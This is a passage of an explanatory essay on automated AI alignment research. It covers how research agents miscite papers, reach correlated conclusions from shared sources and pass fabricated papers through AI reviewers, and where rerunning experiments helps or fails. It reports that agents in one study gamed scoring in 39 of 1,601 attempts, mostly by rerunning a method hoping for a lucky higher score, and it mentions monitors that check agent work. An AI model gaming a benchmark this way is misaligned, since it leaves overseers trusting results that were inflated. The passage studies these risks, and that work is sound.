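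Errors also get into what the agents write. Before testing a method, an agent has to write a short paper about it with at least five references. In one published example, the agent cites "Behavioural Consistency Training" by Chua and Evans, from 2025. The human proposal printed beside it gives the same arXiv identifier for a 2024 paper by Chua and colleagues on "bias-augmented consistency training". The identifier dates from March 2024, so the agent probably got the details wrong. Two automatic monitors check the agents' work for forbidden training data and mismatches between the paper and the code, but they aren't designed to catch bad references.

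The mistake probably did no harm, because the agent's method had to pass a test regardless of its references. A false paper about a training method would also do limited damage in this system, because the agent would train a model for about 30 minutes, get a poor score and try something else.

A false claim about measurement could be much worse. One of the librarians covers why each failure arises and what is wrong with the usual ways of measuring it. Suppose a paper wrongly reports that a benchmark detects deception when it detects vague answers. Agents could then raise the score for days without making the model more honest, and each success would seem to confirm the paper. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by having people choose and inspect the benchmarks, but a more independent agent might choose them itself.

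Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) make this argument more generally in *AI for Auto-Research*, warning that early errors can grow in later stages of a project, especially if agents write plausible text without tracking the evidence behind it. For alignment, this is still an argument about what could happen, because the evidence above shows only that agents use what they read and sometimes cite it wrongly.

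Agents adopted many false conclusions in the tests described earlier, but the rate may differ for alignment questions that an agent can investigate by experiment. To measure this, researchers could use a system like Chen and colleagues', add a false entry to the survey in half of the runs, and compare how long the agents pursued it and whether it changed their final conclusions. The test should include false claims about both methods and benchmarks, because the agents' own experiments would expose only the false claims about methods.

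### Many agents with the same source

When many agents work on one problem, their agreement can look like confirmation. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery followed an approach from one 2023 paper, and 95% of the methods for power seeking used the same family of training methods. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues gave nine agents no separate starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches.

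The popular approach may simply be good, so convergence on it isn't evidence of a mistake. On two of the ten failures, the agents also abandoned it for another family of methods that had scored better.

The danger is greater when AI systems have no score to correct them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a badly misleading safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. A forum post of the same name explains that research results share assumptions and methods, and that the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Anyone who treats the agents' conclusions as independent will be too confident in the combined evidence, even if no piece of it is wrong.

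A small calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose five agents check a claim. There is a 5% chance that their shared survey misleads all of them, and if it doesn't, each agent still has a 5% chance of making its own mistake. The probability that all five are wrong is

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05^5 \approx 5\%.$$

A single agent would be wrong just under 10% of the time, so using five only halves the risk. If each agent were wrong just as often but independently of the others, all five would be wrong in about one in 113,000 cases.

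Giving each agent its own literature search would remove some of this dependence, though agents running on the same model may still pick the same papers and misread them in the same way. Using models from different companies should help further. It is unclear whether such variety improves performance. Wen and colleagues' agents did much better when each started from a different direction, while Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents different human ideas. Variety may still be worthwhile when the aim is to catch errors.

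### AI-written papers as evidence for AI systems

AI systems can now write papers faster than people can check them. Kong and colleagues cite one system that produced complete papers for about $15 each and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. They also report that papers from fully automated systems don't yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences, but a paper can appear on a preprint server or a company blog without meeting those standards.

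One possible safeguard is to have other AI systems review the papers, but this worked poorly in one test. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had three language models review papers that an AI agent had written without running any experiments. They set the acceptance threshold using real submissions to a leading machine learning conference. In the worst case, the reviewers accepted 82% of the fabricated papers. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still gave it a passing score. Asking them to look for fabrication helped little, and their detection was barely better than chance.

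The reviewers were 2025 models that saw only the paper. A newer reviewer that could run the code and inspect the raw data might do much better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an AI review as a credential. If an assistant uses AI reviews at all, it should read the stated concerns and not just the score.

Chen and colleagues' agents already use each other's writing as evidence. They post results to a shared forum and can add entries to the survey during a run. Removing the forum reduced the score on flattery from 23.3% to 17.1%, again in single runs. This kind of feedback is fairly safe. A separate program calculates every score, and an agent has to finalise its method description before it sees the result, so it can't invent a success and pass it on.

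Papers on the open web come with no such guarantee. An agent might write a paper with a false result, an AI reviewer might approve it, and other agents might then cite it. Jiang and colleagues tested only the reviewing step. The bixonimania preprints went through more of these steps, but they were a deliberate test in medicine. The full loop is so far a prediction for alignment research.

An assistant can weaken the loop by tracing every claim back to an experiment. Ten AI-written papers that restate one measurement add no evidence beyond that measurement. An AI-written paper should count as new evidence only if it reports a new experiment and gives access to the code or the raw results.

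### Rerunning experiments as a safeguard

There is a good case that bad journals will do little harm in this field. Florath found that arXiv papers rarely cite predatory venues. Much alignment research also consists of experiments on models anyone can download. If a paper reports that a training method makes a small model more honest, an agent can test the claim by training the model itself, and then it matters much less who published the paper.

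Agents also make such checks cheaper. Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing. At those prices, a laboratory could rerun every result that an important decision depends on.

Reruns are especially good at exposing lucky results. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The top-scoring method will then appear about 5 points better than it is. Testing it again with new random settings removes that advantage. Some agents have tried to exploit luck. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those 39 the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a higher score.

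A failed rerun is harder to interpret than a successful one because, as Kong and colleagues point out, AI-written code can run without errors and still carry out the wrong algorithm. Suppose an agent reproduces 60% of true results and 5% of false ones. A success multiplies the odds that the result is true by 12 (0.60 / 0.05), while a failure cuts them by a little more than half (0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42). So an agent shouldn't dismiss a paper after one failed attempt, particularly if it hasn't checked its own code.

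People may also struggle to supervise the checking. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact. Each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes with dense technical notes, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents' scores also often failed to capture the alignment question they were supposed to represent.

### Where reruns do not help

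Conceptual research often contains nothing to rerun. Cotton-Barratt counts choosing what to measure as conceptual work, and considers such work harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of progress. An experiment can show that a method raises a deception score, but somebody still has to argue that the score captures what matters about deception.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, provides an example of such an argument. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Starting from METR's estimate that overall progress has doubled, Cotra reasons that the discovery of better algorithms must have sped up two to three times, because part of overall progress comes from bigger computers. Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to those discoveries, along with computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model,

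$$\text{speed of discovery} = \text{labour}^{\alpha} \times \text{computing}^{1-\alpha}.$$

If labour and computing matter equally, $\alpha$ is 0.5. With computing unchanged, doubling the speed of discovery then requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires $3^2 = 9$ times. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

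An assistant can learn more about this argument by testing its assumptions than by noting that it appeared in a newsletter. If $\alpha$ were 0.7, tripling the speed would require only $3^{1/0.7} \approx 4.8$ times the labour, about half as much as before. A good summary would therefore present the factor of ten as an estimate that depends on $\alpha$, and the assistant would look for published objections to the model before writing it. The staff's similar figure is weak support because it comes from informal impressions.

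Claims about future systems are also hard to assess because nobody can experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers use substitutes instead. Wen and colleagues, for example, had a weak model supervise a strong one. Other teams can repeat that experiment, but repeating it won't show how closely the substitute resembles people supervising a much more capable AI. Results may not carry over even between existing models, since the method that worked on small models brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each test slow and expensive.

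For such claims, an assistant has to judge the reasoning and how closely the experiment resembles the future case. If its agents all learned the same assumptions from the same papers, consulting more agents will not supply the missing evidence.
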